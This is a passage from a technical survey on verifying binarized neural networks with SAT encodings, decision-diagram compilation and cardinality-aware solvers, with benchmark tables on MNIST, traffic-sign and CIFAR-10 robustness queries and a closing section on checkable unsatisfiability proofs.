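Narodytska and colleagues encode each neuron separately, while Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues in Munich looked for computations that neurons could share. Their 2017 paper, *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, treats a BNN as a digital circuit and applies chip designers' tools to it. Each neuron is a small module that compares its inputs with its weights by XNOR, counts the matches and outputs 1 if at least half of the inputs match. Their networks have no batch normalization, so the threshold is always half the number of inputs, counting the bias as an input.

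They wire the modules together into the network and attach another module that outputs 1 when the network does something undesirable. The result is a miter, the hardware-verification term for a circuit whose single output should always be 0. The standard logic-synthesis programs Yosys and ABC translate the miter into CNF, and the SAT solver CryptoMiniSat searches for an input that makes the output 1.

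Cheng and colleagues also prove that verifying BNNs is NP-complete, by translating in the opposite direction, from formula to network. A clause such as $x_3\vee\neg x_5\vee x_6$ becomes a neuron computing $-x_3+x_5-x_6-x_7-1$, with $x_7$ fixed at +1. The sum is +1 if the clause is false and at most −1 otherwise. A CNF formula with three literals per clause therefore becomes a one-layer BNN, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when some input makes every neuron output −1.

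The direct circuit translation was too slow for networks with thousands of inputs and neurons. The remedy uses the fact that weights have only two values, so two neurons in the same layer will agree on many of them. Wherever they agree, they count the same matches. Take three neurons with six inputs and these weights, written as 0 and 1:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
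| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 have the same weights on inputs 0 and 2, and neurons 2 and 3 have the same weights on inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5. Counting each shared group once reduces the number of input positions to count from 18 to 12, because neuron 2's count is the sum of the two shared counts.

A factoring is a set $I$ of at least two neurons and a set $J$ of inputs on which all those neurons have the same weights. It saves $(|I|-1)\cdot|J|$ positions. No weight may belong to two factorings in the same layer.

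Cheng and colleagues show that even finding the single factoring with the largest saving is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the maximum edge biclique problem: given a graph with two groups of vertices, find a set $A$ from one group and a set $B$ from the other such that every vertex in $A$ has an edge to every vertex in $B$ and the number of these edges is as large as possible. The proof turns one group into neurons, the other into inputs, and each edge into a connection with weight 1. It also adds a neuron connected to every input, so that a factoring that includes this neuron saves exactly as many positions as the biclique has edges.

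There is probably no polynomial-time approximation scheme for finding the best factoring either, meaning a method that gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum in polynomial time. If one existed, a randomized algorithm could decide SAT formulas of size $n$ in time $2^{n^{\epsilon}}$ for any constant $\epsilon>0$, which few researchers expect to be possible.

A heuristic can still be useful because any valid factoring keeps the formula exact, and a poor one only saves less. The algorithm goes through the neurons one at a time. For each unused weight of a neuron, it looks for matching groups of other neurons and inputs and keeps the group that saves the most. For large layers, it divides the weight matrix into smaller regions and processes them in parallel.

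They measured the effect on 13 queries about networks for MNIST and for German traffic signs. The networks had three hidden layers of 100, 500 or 1,000 neurons. The queries were of the form "can the network give high scores to two classes at once?", such as a stop sign and a priority-road sign. The time limit was 90 minutes on a machine with 250 GB of memory.

| Network | Score required for both classes | Result | Without factoring | With factoring |
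|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 18% | input found | 2 min 16 s | 54 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 30% | input found | 2 min 20 s | 57 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 60% | input found | timeout | 10 min 50 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 90% | proved impossible | 2 min 5 s | 1 min 0 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 18% | input found | 10 min 28 s | 4 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 30% | input found | 10 min 47 s | 4 min 52 s |
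| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 40% | input found | 10 min 48 s | 4 min 19 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 60% | unknown | timeout | timeout |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 95% | proved impossible | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 1,000 | 12% to 40% (four queries) | input found | out of memory | 9 min 28 s to 9 min 44 s |

Where both versions finished, factoring usually made the solver two to two and a half times faster. The larger gain was in memory, since the biggest network could not be handled without factoring. The unsolved query probably lies close to the point where the answer changes from possible to impossible, which Cheng and colleagues suspect is why it is so hard.

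The traffic-sign networks are far larger than the one Narodytska and colleagues tested, and the biggest has more than 4 million weights. But the queries also differ in that they allow any input, including images that don't resemble anything, and in 10 of the 13 cases the solver only had to find one example. Just two queries ended in a proof that no such input exists. Factoring halved the time for one of them and lengthened it by about a third for the other, which is weak evidence that sharing counts speeds up proofs of robustness. The two ideas are compatible, however, and Narodytska and colleagues named sharing variables between cardinality constraints as a promising next step.

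## Compiling binarized networks into decision diagrams and circuits, from 2019

A SAT solver answers one question about a network and then mostly starts over for the next. The alternative is to compile the network first, translating its input-output function into a data structure that allows many questions to be answered quickly. Compilation can take hours or run out of memory, but each query afterwards often takes less than a second. The compiled form can also be used to answer questions that are much harder for a SAT solver than finding a single counterexample, such as how many images near a given one the network misclassifies.

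### A neuron as a decision diagram

A binary decision diagram is a graph for evaluating a Boolean function. Each node tests one variable, and evaluation follows the node's true or false edge, from the root down to a leaf that gives the result, 0 or 1. In an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), all paths test the variables in the same order. A reduced OBDD also has no two nodes that compute the same function and no tests that make no difference to the result. For a fixed variable order, every Boolean function has exactly one reduced OBDD.

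The neuron from the earlier example outputs +1 when at least 3 of its 5 literals are true. If we read the literals one by one, we only need to track how many have been true so far. After each literal, all partial assignments with the same count can therefore share a node, which is the idea behind building the diagram by dynamic programming. Some counts need no node because they already determine the output. After three literals, a count of 3 guarantees +1, and a count of 0 guarantees −1 because only two literals are left.

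| Literals read | Counts that leave the output open | Ways to finish with output +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 5, 11 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 4, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

The middle column lists nine nodes, and the two leaves bring the total to 11. *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the general size of "at least $k$ of $n$" as $k(n-k+1)+2$ nodes. The order of the inputs does not affect this number, because each input counts equally. The neuron with 200 inputs and a threshold of 100 needs 10,102 nodes, whereas its sequential counter needed 79,504 clauses.

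### Queries that become cheap

The last column of the table shows how to count the input combinations that produce +1. We fill it in from the bottom, in one pass over the diagram however many inputs the function has. Each node's number is the sum of what its two edges contribute. An edge usually contributes the number of the node it leads to, but if it reaches the 1-leaf early, the remaining inputs are free and it contributes a power of two. For example, after two true literals out of two, a third true literal settles the output and leaves two free inputs, which adds 4, while a false one leads to the node numbered 3, for a total of 7. The root's number is 16, so half of the 32 input combinations produce +1.

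A similar pass finds the smallest number of inputs that must flip to change the output. Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, gives a recursion for this. For an input $x$ with output +1, let $d(v)$ be the number of flips needed from node $v$ onwards:

$$d(v)=\min\big(d(\text{child that } x \text{ selects}),\ 1+d(\text{other child})\big),$$

with $d=0$ at the 0-leaf and $d=\infty$ at the 1-leaf. If exactly three literals of the example neuron are true, one flip is enough. If all five are true, it takes three.

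A function is monotone if switching an input from false to true never switches the output from true to false. In Shih's example of a test, a student who correctly answers every question that another student got right should not get a worse assessment. Checking monotonicity takes time quadratic in the size of the diagram. Comparing two networks is also easy, because they are equivalent exactly when their reduced diagrams, built with the same variable order, are identical.

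Diagrams can also be used to explain a decision. A prime-implicant explanation is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. An algorithm can find one by starting with all the input values and dropping them one at a time, keeping any whose removal would allow the output to change. Each check is fast on an OBDD. Listing every explanation can be impractical because there can be exponentially many. The function "at least 3 of 5" has 10 minimal sets of true literals that force a +1, and "at least 100 of 200" has about $9\times10^{58}$.

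### Larger weights

If the weights are integers other than ±1, the diagram has to distinguish partial sums instead of counts. Let $W$ be the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Every partial sum lies between $-W$ and $W$, so each of the $n$ levels needs at most $2W+1$ nodes, and the whole diagram has $O(nW)$ nodes. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses this bound to compile neurons in $O(nW)$ time. Real-valued weights can be scaled up and rounded to integers, but each extra decimal digit makes $W$ ten times larger.

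Without a limit on the weights, the bound is $O(2^{n/2})$. After $i$ inputs there are at most $2^i$ partial sums, and the remaining $n-i$ inputs have only $2^{n-i}$ combinations, so only about $2^{n-i}$ sums need separate nodes. The diagram is therefore widest in the middle. The bound is small for a 3 × 3 convolution filter, which has only 9 inputs, but it is about $10^{15}$ for a neuron with 100 inputs.

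Shi and colleagues also show that compiling a neuron is NP-hard. One way to see why is to compile $\langle w,x\rangle\ge0$ and $\langle w,x\rangle\ge1$ with the same variable order and compare the results. The two functions differ exactly when some choice of signs makes the weighted sum zero, that is, when the weights split into two groups with equal totals. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete. This is consistent with the $O(nW)$ bound, since $W$ can be exponential in the number of digits needed to write the weights.

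Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, avoid having to choose a variable order. Their algorithm treats the neuron as something to learn. It adds one layer of tests at a time, picks the most informative variable for each layer, and merges nodes where the neuron outputs +1 for a similar share of inputs. The result has size

$$O\Big(\frac{n^2}{\rho^4}\ln\frac1\rho\Big),\qquad \rho=\min_x\frac{|\langle w,x\rangle+b|}{\sum_j|w_j|}.$$

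The margin $\rho$ measures how far the neuron stays from a tie. In experiments on convolutional networks, the method led to smaller final formulas and faster verification. Its guarantee doesn't help for neurons with ±1 weights, because their margin is at most $1/n$. The bound is then at least on the order of $n^6\ln n$, while simple counting gives about $n^2/4$. The algorithm also goes through all $2^n$ inputs of the neuron, so it is practical only for small filters.

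### Why whole networks are harder

A diagram for one neuron needs a node for each possible count. A layer contains many neurons that read the same inputs, so its diagram needs a node for each *combination* of counts. With ten neurons and 64 inputs, there could be as many as $2^{32}$, or about 4 billion, combinations halfway through the inputs. The next layer then applies thresholds to the results, which may make these combinations equivalent again.

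Variable order also starts to matter. Suppose a network checks whether $x_i$ equals $y_i$ for every $i$ from 1 to $m$. Each comparison takes two neurons with two inputs each, and one more neuron combines the results. If the diagram tests each $y_i$ directly after $x_i$, it has $3m+2$ nodes. If it tests all the $x$ variables first, it needs a separate node for each of their $2^m$ settings, because each setting matches a different $y$. For $m=20$, the first order gives 62 nodes and the second gives more than a million. Finding the best order is NP-hard.

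Some functions have an exponentially large OBDD in every order, the classic example being the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers. Neurons can act as AND, OR and NOT gates, so a sparsely connected binarized network can copy a multiplication circuit gate by gate, and it then has no small OBDD either. A compiler that always ran in polynomial time would also give a polynomial-time solution to the verification problem that Cheng and colleagues proved NP-complete, because one can tell immediately from a reduced OBDD whether any input produces the output 1.

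Sentential decision diagrams (SDDs) relax the one-variable-at-a-time rule. An SDD node splits the variables into two sets $X$ and $Y$ and writes the function as

$$(g_0(X)\wedge h_0(Y))\vee\dots\vee(g_k(X)\wedge h_k(Y)),$$

where exactly one $g_i$ is true for any setting of $X$. For instance, one node can express "if $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree, then $y_1\vee y_2$, otherwise $y_1\wedge y_2$". An OBDD is the special case where $X$ always contains a single variable. SDDs support almost all the same fast operations, and for some functions they are exponentially smaller.

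### From neurons to circuits

*Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits* (Choi, Shi and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper from UCLA, was the first attempt to compile whole networks this way. The method compiles every neuron into an OBDD, rewrites each OBDD as a small circuit, and connects the circuits as the neurons are connected. The networks have binary inputs and step activations, but their weights can be real numbers. Training uses smooth sigmoid activations, and step functions replace them afterwards.

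The connected circuit computes the same function as the network, but counting its satisfying inputs is still hard, so the last step is to turn the circuit into an SDD, working from the inputs to the output. Combining two diagrams can produce one as large as the product of their sizes, and a network requires many such combinations. The 2019 method worked only for networks with dozens of inputs.

Shi and colleagues' faster neuron compiler let them compile larger networks. They compiled convolutional networks that classify 16 × 16 black-and-white images from USPS, a dataset of handwritten digits, over all $2^{256}$ possible inputs. The case study in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* compares two highly accurate networks trained on the same data. Averaged over all possible images, changing the first network's decision took 11.77 pixel flips, while changing the second's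 took only 3.62. Neither test accuracy nor a handful of yes-or-no robustness queries would have revealed this difference.

However, nearly all of those $2^{256}$ images look like random noise. Tang and colleagues argue that an average over all of them has little practical meaning, so they average over images from the dataset instead. The comparison still shows that two accurate networks can have very different decision functions, but it is weaker evidence that the first network is safer on real digits.

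Bertossi and León's later paper, *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation*, uses compiled circuits to explain a network's decisions by computing Shap scores, which measure how much each input contributed. It compiles binary networks into circuits in which the inputs of an AND gate share no variables and the inputs of an OR gate are never true together, so counts can be multiplied at AND gates and added at OR gates. Bertossi and León report that this takes far less time than computing the scores by running the network as a black box.

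### Learning the diagram with a SAT solver

Shih, Darwiche and Choi took a different route at the SAT conference in 2019. Instead of building the diagram from the neurons up, they learn it from examples, and only for a chosen region of inputs. Shih's thesis describes the procedure, which adapts an algorithm that Dana Angluin designed in 1987 for learning finite automata:

1. Start with a very small OBDD as the hypothesis.
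2. Encode the network, the hypothesis and the region as CNF, and use a SAT solver to look for an input in the region on which the network and the hypothesis disagree.
3. If there is one, run the network on further inputs to find out which node of the hypothesis lumps together cases that should be separate. Split that node and go back to step 2.
4. If there is none, the hypothesis is exact on the region.

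The network encoding comes from Narodytska and colleagues. Learning a final diagram with $N$ nodes over $m$ variables takes $N$ calls to the SAT solver and $6N^2+N\log m$ runs of the network. The learner can start from its existing diagram to enlarge the region later.

The experiments used networks that distinguish the digit 0 from the digit 8. One was a convolutional network with 256 binary inputs and 97% accuracy. Each region contained every image within a given number of pixel flips of a central image, which was a 0, an 8 or a drawing of a smile. The time limit was one hour.

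| Flips allowed | Images in region | Around the 0 | Around the 8 | Around the smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 178 million | 12 nodes, 2 s | 64 nodes, 18 s | 622 nodes, 138 s |
| 5 | 9.0 billion | 220 nodes, 29 s | 573 nodes, 250 s | 3,269 nodes, 1,661 s |
| 6 | 378 billion | 1,469 nodes, 450 s | 3,345 nodes, 3,486 s | no result |

The diagrams are tiny compared with the regions. Shih suggests that the smile was harder because the training data contained nothing like it, so the network's behaviour there has less structure.

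For up to three pixel flips, the diagrams for both digits were a single constant, so the network was robust. One SAT call could also have proved this. At six flips the network was no longer robust, and the diagrams show that it misclassified 20,413,779 of the 378 billion images around the 0 (0.005%) and 0.05% of those around the 8. The diagrams also provide explanations. For example, any image within six flips of the 0 is classified correctly if 12 particular pixels are unchanged.

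The method was slow on fully connected networks. The one in the thesis had only 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons, yet compiling it for inputs within four flips of the smile image took 3,336 seconds. Most of that time went into SAT calls, since each node added to the diagram requires another call.

### Compiling one block at a time

*BDD4BNN* (2021) returned to using the network's structure, this time for fully binarized networks and limited regions. Zhang and colleagues extended the tool in their 2023 journal article and named the new version BNNQuanalyst.

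Each neuron becomes a diagram for a cardinality constraint, "at least $k$ of $n$". The input region also becomes such a diagram, because "at most $r$ pixels differ from the original" is a cardinality constraint too. The tool then builds one diagram per block that relates the block's inputs to its outputs. To join two blocks, it combines their diagrams and eliminates the variables between them. In the worst case, this elimination is exponential in the number of variables.

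A step called input propagation makes this feasible. Before compiling a block, the tool works out which activation patterns can reach it from the region and ignores the rest. On a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, a region of two flips took 0.42 seconds with this step, but the tool hit the eight-hour limit without it.

Without a small region, there is little to propagate. These are the results for the full input space, using 39 parallel workers:

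| Inputs | Hidden layers | Accuracy on MNIST | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25, 20 | 15% | 16,834 | 0.26 s |
| 16 | 64, 32, 20 | 25% | 19,535 | 0.96 s |
| 25 | 25, 25, 20 | 34% | 5,071,376 | 13 s |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27% | 153,448,311 | 111 s |
| 64 | 10 | 49% | – | over 8 hours |

The last network has only one hidden layer of ten neurons, so depth isn't the problem. None of these networks is accurate enough to be useful, and the tool could not compile any of the larger ones over the full input space.

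The results for small regions are very different. The next table gives average times for ten MNIST images, again with 39 workers. Where some runs failed, the average includes only the successful ones.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Accuracy | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50, 20 | 71% | 1.1 s | 1.7 s | 5.6 s | 50 s |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 77% | 2.8 s | 5.9 s | 45 s | 1,086 s (2 failed) |
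| 784 | 100 | 85% | 70 s | 102 s | 1,962 s (1 failed) | 5,702 s (8 failed) |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 87% | 36 s | 45 s | 38 s | 272 s |

The deepest network was among the easiest to compile, and layer width seems to matter most. Robustness also helps. For the region within four flips of the image of a 0, the deep network's diagram had 3,901 nodes, almost exactly the number needed to represent the region alone, because the network gives the same answer everywhere in it.

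Zhang and colleagues also ran their tool on Shih's network with 64 inputs. On their machine, learning the diagram for inputs within five flips of the smile took 25,645 seconds, while constructing it directly took 0.09 seconds. Learning treats the network almost as a black box, which seems to be a very slow way to obtain a function whose structure is already known.

### What the counts revealed about robustness

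Flipping a single pixel could change the answer of a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons on seven of the ten images. The deep network with 784 inputs was robust to two flips on every image except the 7, and to four flips on every image except the 2, 7, 8 and 9.

Counting shows how often a network fails near a given image. The network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons gave a different label from the original to an average of 1,093,783 of the about 4.1 million images within four flips, or roughly 27%. Shih's convolutional network failed on 0.005% of the images around the 0. A SAT solver would report both networks as "not robust", without showing this difference.

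The diagrams also show which wrong labels a network gives. The deep network's wrong labels were always 3, 4 or 9. This matters when some errors are worse than others. For example, it may be acceptable to mistake a dog for a cat but not a tree for a car.

### When compilation repays its cost

Compiling a network into a diagram usually isn't worthwhile for a single yes-or-no question. Shih's method makes one SAT call per node, so it may make thousands of calls to build a diagram when one call would have determined whether the network is robust. Compilation is more useful when there are many questions about the same region. On the network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons and a region of four flips, the single-threaded tool averaged 1,285 seconds per task, of which counting took less than 5. If a SAT solver needed a minute for each question, building the diagram would save time after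 24 questions. But those questions must all concern the same image, and a test set has thousands of images.

Compilation can be worthwhile even for a single exact count. The main alternative is approximate counting with a SAT-based tool. One such tool finished 294 of 360 counting tasks within eight hours each, while BNNQuanalyst finished all 360. Yang and colleagues later produced checkable certificates for SAT-based approximate counting.

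The main objection to compilation is its limited scale. The two networks with 784 inputs have roughly 79,000 and 47,000 weights, whereas Narodytska and colleagues had already handled 198,000 with plain SAT, and Cheng and colleagues more than 4 million on easier queries. The usual reply is that compiling small regions around real images is enough. This is reasonable because robustness is a local property and small changes in grey levels flip only a few binarized pixels. With 25 randomly chosen pixels free to change and the rest fixed, BNNQuanalyst compiled all twelve networks tested, taking 0.6 to 485 seconds on average.

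But many of these regions are so small that a diagram is hardly necessary. A region with 25 free pixels contains about 34 million images, and the region within four flips of a 100-pixel image contains about 4 million. A computer can run a small binarized network on all of them and count the errors. Diagrams have a clearer advantage on larger regions, such as the 15.7 billion images within four flips of a 784-pixel digit, which took 38 seconds on average for the deep, narrow network. For the network with a single layer of 100 neurons, the analysis could not be completed at five flips on eight of the ten images.

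## SAT solvers that handle cardinality constraints directly, from 2020

SAT solvers spend much of their time on a binarized network processing clauses that only encode counting. For a neuron with $n$ inputs and threshold $b$, a sequential counter needs on the order of $nb$ auxiliary variables and clauses. Researchers have tried to reduce this number with better encodings. From 2020, they also built solvers that count inputs directly, without these clauses.

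### Counting by sorting

A cardinality network sorts the literals so that the true ones come first. At least $b$ literals are then true exactly when the $b$-th output is true. The building block is a comparator, which takes two bits and outputs their OR followed by their AND. Sorting four literals takes five comparators. The first two sort each pair:

$$p_1=l_1\vee l_2,\quad p_2=l_1\wedge l_2,\qquad q_1=l_3\vee l_4,\quad q_2=l_3\wedge l_4 .$$

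The next two compare the first outputs of the pairs with each other, and then the second outputs:

$$y_1=p_1\vee q_1,\quad c=p_1\wedge q_1,\qquad d=p_2\vee q_2,\quad y_4=p_2\wedge q_2 .$$

The last one sorts the middle two, giving $y_2=c\vee d$ and $y_3=c\wedge d$. If $l_2$ is false and the other three literals are true, $c$ and $d$ are both true and the output is 1, 1, 1, 0.

A neuron with threshold 2 needs only $y_2$, so the encoder can drop the gates for $y_1$, $y_3$ and $y_4$. That leaves seven gates of three clauses each, plus two clauses that tie $y_2$ to the neuron's output, or 23 clauses in total. The sequential counter for the same neuron takes 26, so the saving at this size is only three clauses.

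For wide neurons, a cardinality network is much smaller than a sequential counter, because it grows as $n\log^2 b$. Even a complete sorting network for 256 inputs, built by odd-even merging, has only 3,839 comparators, or about 23,000 clauses. It could handle the neuron with 200 inputs and a threshold of 100, for which the sequential counter needed 79,504 clauses. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, used cardinality networks to encode BNNs with up to about 51,000 parameters. Their largest formulas still had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses.

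### A neuron as two inequalities

Pseudo-Boolean solvers take linear inequalities over literals, with integer coefficients, as their input. In that language, a neuron needs no auxiliary variables. The reified constraint $v\Leftrightarrow\sum_j l_j\ge D$ becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^n l_j+D\,\neg v\ \ge\ D,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^n \neg l_j+(n-D+1)\,v\ \ge\ n-D+1 .$$

If $v$ is true, the first inequality requires at least $D$ literals to be true, and the second holds automatically. If $v$ is false, the first holds automatically, and the second requires at least $n-D+1$ literals to be false. For the earlier neuron that outputs +1 when at least 3 of its 5 literals are true, both coefficients are 3.

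Some SAT solvers, such as MiniCARD, handle cardinality constraints natively but do not accept coefficients. To use MiniCARD, Kovásznai, Gajdár and Narodytska (2021), in *Portfolio solver for verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, write the literal $\neg v$ into the sum $D$ times instead of giving it the coefficient $D$.

Pseudo-Boolean solvers can also add inequalities, which sometimes makes a huge difference. Suppose a second neuron has the opposite weights and also outputs +1 when at least 3 of its 5 literals are true. For both neurons to output +1, at least 3 of the $l_j$ must be true and at least 3 must be false. Adding the two inequalities gives $5\ge6$, a contradiction, so the neurons can't both output +1.

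A solver that only counts can't detect a contradiction until it has guessed some inputs. It also has to explain each contradiction as a clause over the neurons' inputs and outputs, and each clause covers only one group of inputs. Ruling out a contradictory combination takes at least 20 such clauses with 5 inputs, and at least 705,432 with 21 inputs and a threshold of 11. Clause encodings suffer less from this weakness because their auxiliary variables let the solver learn facts about partial counts, so it isn't obvious in advance that removing the counting clauses should help.

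### How MiniSatCS propagates

Jia and Rinard built MiniSatCS by extending the SAT solver MiniSat 2.2. MiniSatCS stores each neuron as a single constraint and keeps running counts of how many of the constraint's literals are known to be true and how many are known to be false. When a variable changes, the solver updates the counts for the constraints that contain it instead of rescanning their inputs.

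Let $t$ be the number of true literals and $u$ the number still unassigned. In the "at least $D$" form, the solver can infer the neuron's output in two situations:

- if $t\ge D$, then $v$ must be true;
- if $t+u<D$, then $v$ must be false.

Jia and Rinard call this target-inferring. In the other direction, operand-inferring, the output is known and the solver works out the inputs:

- if $v$ is true and $t+u=D$, every unassigned literal must be true;
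- if $v$ is false and $t=D-1$, every unassigned literal must be false.

Here are both rules applied to the 3-of-5 neuron. The output starts unknown in the first run, and a later layer has already forced it to +1 in the second.

| Run | New assignment | $t$ | $u$ | What the solver infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $l_1$ true | 1 | 4 | nothing |
| 1 | $l_3$ true | 2 | 3 | nothing |
| 1 | $l_2$ false | 2 | 2 | nothing |
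| 1 | $l_4$ true | 3 | 1 | $v$ is true |
| 2 | $v$ true | 0 | 5 | nothing |
| 2 | $l_2$ false | 0 | 4 | nothing |
| 2 | $l_5$ false | 0 | 3 | $l_1$, $l_3$ and $l_4$ are true |

A conflict-driven solver must also be able to give a reason for every inference, so that it can trace a conflict back to the guesses behind it. It writes a reason as an ordinary clause only when it needs one, and clause learning then works as usual. The reason for $v$ in the first run is $\neg l_1\vee\neg l_3\vee\neg l_4\vee v$, and the reason for $l_1$ in the second run is $\neg v\vee l_2\vee l_5\vee l_1$.

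Propagation on a sequential counter's clauses reaches the same conclusions, so MiniSatCS doesn't infer more at each step than MiniSat does on the encoded formula. But it uses far less memory and makes far fewer intermediate assignments. MiniSatCS also still faces the obstacle that Narodytska described. While a neuron's output is unknown, knowing a few of its inputs forces nothing, as the first three rows of the table show.

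Jia and Rinard made two smaller changes. They turned off phase saving, a heuristic that reuses a variable's last value, and let the solver pick values at random, which was faster on BNNs. They also cached the network's constraints between queries, since only the input constraints and the class to attack change from one image to the next. Caching cut the time to build the formula by a factor of ten on large networks.

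### The comparison with other solvers

The first test used a fully connected MNIST network with layers of 500, 300, 200, 100 and 10 neurons. MiniSatCS was more than a hundred times faster than unmodified MiniSat with sequential counters. It was also hundreds of times faster than the SAT solver Glucose had been in a result that Narodytska and colleagues published in 2020 for the same architecture. The Glucose comparison is weaker evidence about solvers because the two groups verified different networks. Jia and Rinard's network had 29,000 parameters and 97.4% accuracy, while the earlier one had 20,000 parameters and 95.2% accuracy.

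The convolutional networks give a cleaner comparison because every solver got the same queries. The small architecture has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the large one has four convolutional and three fully connected. Jia and Rinard trained all but the last network in the table with methods that make verification easier. "Hardened" means that the training data included attacked images. The competitors are MiniSat with each of the two clause encodings, the SMT solver Z3, which supports pseudo-Boolean constraints, and the pseudo-Boolean solver RoundingSat. The table gives the mean solving time in seconds over 40 test images, with a limit of one hour per image.

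| Network | MiniSatCS | MiniSat, sequential counters | MiniSat, cardinality networks | Z3 | RoundingSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.002 | 2.249 | – | 0.089 | 0.048 |
| MNIST, small, hardened | 0.001 | 0.060 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| MNIST, large | 0.664 | 225.9 | – | 146.6 | 33.9 |
| MNIST, large, hardened | 0.005 | 0.242 | 0.388 | 0.530 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 0.003 | 3.981 | – | 0.590 | 0.081 |
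| CIFAR-10, large | 1.415 | 168.1 | – | 3,515 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-10, small, less solver-friendly | 0.267 | 327.3 | – | 411.6 | 0.361 |

MiniSatCS had the lowest mean time in every comparison that Jia and Rinard ran, by factors from 1.35 to about 5,100. Cardinality networks were faster than sequential counters on one of the two neural networks where both ran and slower on the other. Jia and Rinard attribute this to the neural networks' low thresholds, because when $b$ is 3 or 4, it hardly matters whether the encoding grows with $b$ or with its squared logarithm.

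RoundingSat came closest to MiniSatCS on the three networks that were hardest to verify. One is in the last row of the table. The other two are large hardened CIFAR-10 networks, on which MiniSatCS averaged 242 and 206 seconds, against 517 and 301 for RoundingSat. A few very slow images dominate those averages, though, and MiniSatCS was still 10 to 25 times faster on the median image. Adding inequalities may start to help on hard cases, where the search is long, but three networks with 40 images each are too few to tell. RoundingSat was also faster than MiniSat on every network in the table, so avoiding the clause encoding seems to help both kinds of solver.

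### Running several solvers at once

None of the other solvers was consistently second. Z3 ran out of time on 92% of the images for the large CIFAR-10 network, yet it beat RoundingSat on one of the large MNIST networks. When running times are this unpredictable, it can make sense to start several solvers on the same query and take the first answer.

Kovásznai and colleagues built such a portfolio in Python. It translates one description of the network into the input languages of SAT, SMT and mixed-integer solvers and runs them in parallel. It supports several clause encodings, including both described above. The tool represents pixel perturbations as small bit-vectors. If a pixel may change by up to 3 grey levels, the tool shifts the change to the range 0 to 6, which fits in three bits. A pixel with value 98 and a binarization threshold of 100 then flips when the shifted value is at least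 5. The tool bit-blasts these comparisons into clauses.

Kovásznai and colleagues single out the pairing of MiniCARD with Z3, which verified robustness and equivalence of medium-sized networks in reasonable time. Both solvers handle cardinality constraints without encoding them as clauses, which is consistent with Jia and Rinard's results. Palanek and Kovásznai (2020), in *Adding Cardinality Constraint Support to CryptoMiniSat for Analysing Neural Networks*, set out to add native support for these constraints to CryptoMiniSat, another established solver.

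### Why "no counterexample" was hard to check

Anyone can check a solver's counterexample by running the network on it and seeing whether the label changes, but when the solver reports that none exists, the user has to trust it. Solvers have bugs, and tools in the annual neural-network verification competition have repeatedly returned wrong answers.

The SAT community's remedy is to make solvers write a proof. The simplest kind lists the learned clauses in the order they were learned. A separate program checks each clause by assuming it is false and propagating through the earlier clauses until it reaches a conflict. The clause $p\vee\neg u$ from the earlier example of conflict-driven search passes this test because setting $p$ to false and $u$ to true forces $v$ and $w$ to be false, which contradicts $v\vee w$.

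Standard SAT proof checkers can't verify the reasoning of MiniSatCS, Jia and Rinard's solver. It handles each neuron's counting constraint directly instead of encoding it as clauses. Its reason clauses are derived from that constraint, and standard SAT proof formats can't express the constraint.

### Proofs with neurons in them

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) extended both the solver and the proof format. Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, takes clauses, neurons and XOR constraints, which require an odd number of literals to be true. It propagates by the same rules as MiniSatCS but gives shorter reasons. Suppose the 3-of-5 neuron has output −1, but four of its literals are true. MiniSatCS puts all four into the conflict clause, while CryptoMiniSat-BNN includes only three, which are enough to explain the conflict, so its clause rules out twice as many assignments. With proofs turned off, the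 new solver was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS on 960 queries, and its slowest query took 75 seconds instead of 309.

A small example in the paper has four variables and five constraints:

1. the clause $x_1\vee\neg x_2$;
2. the clause $\neg x_1\vee x_3$;
3. the clause $\neg x_4$;
4. the XOR constraint $x_1\oplus\neg x_2\oplus\neg x_3=1$;
5. the neuron $x_4\Leftrightarrow(x_1+\neg x_2+x_3\ge2)$.

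The proof that no assignment satisfies all five goes like this:

| Derived clause | Justification |
|---|---|
| $\neg x_1\vee\neg x_3$ | the neuron, with $x_4$ false |
| $x_2\vee\neg x_3$ | the neuron, with $x_4$ false |
| $\neg x_3$ | the two clauses above and $x_1\vee\neg x_2$ |
| $\neg x_1$ | $\neg x_3$ and $\neg x_1\vee x_3$ |
| $\neg x_2$ | $\neg x_1$ and $x_1\vee\neg x_2$ |
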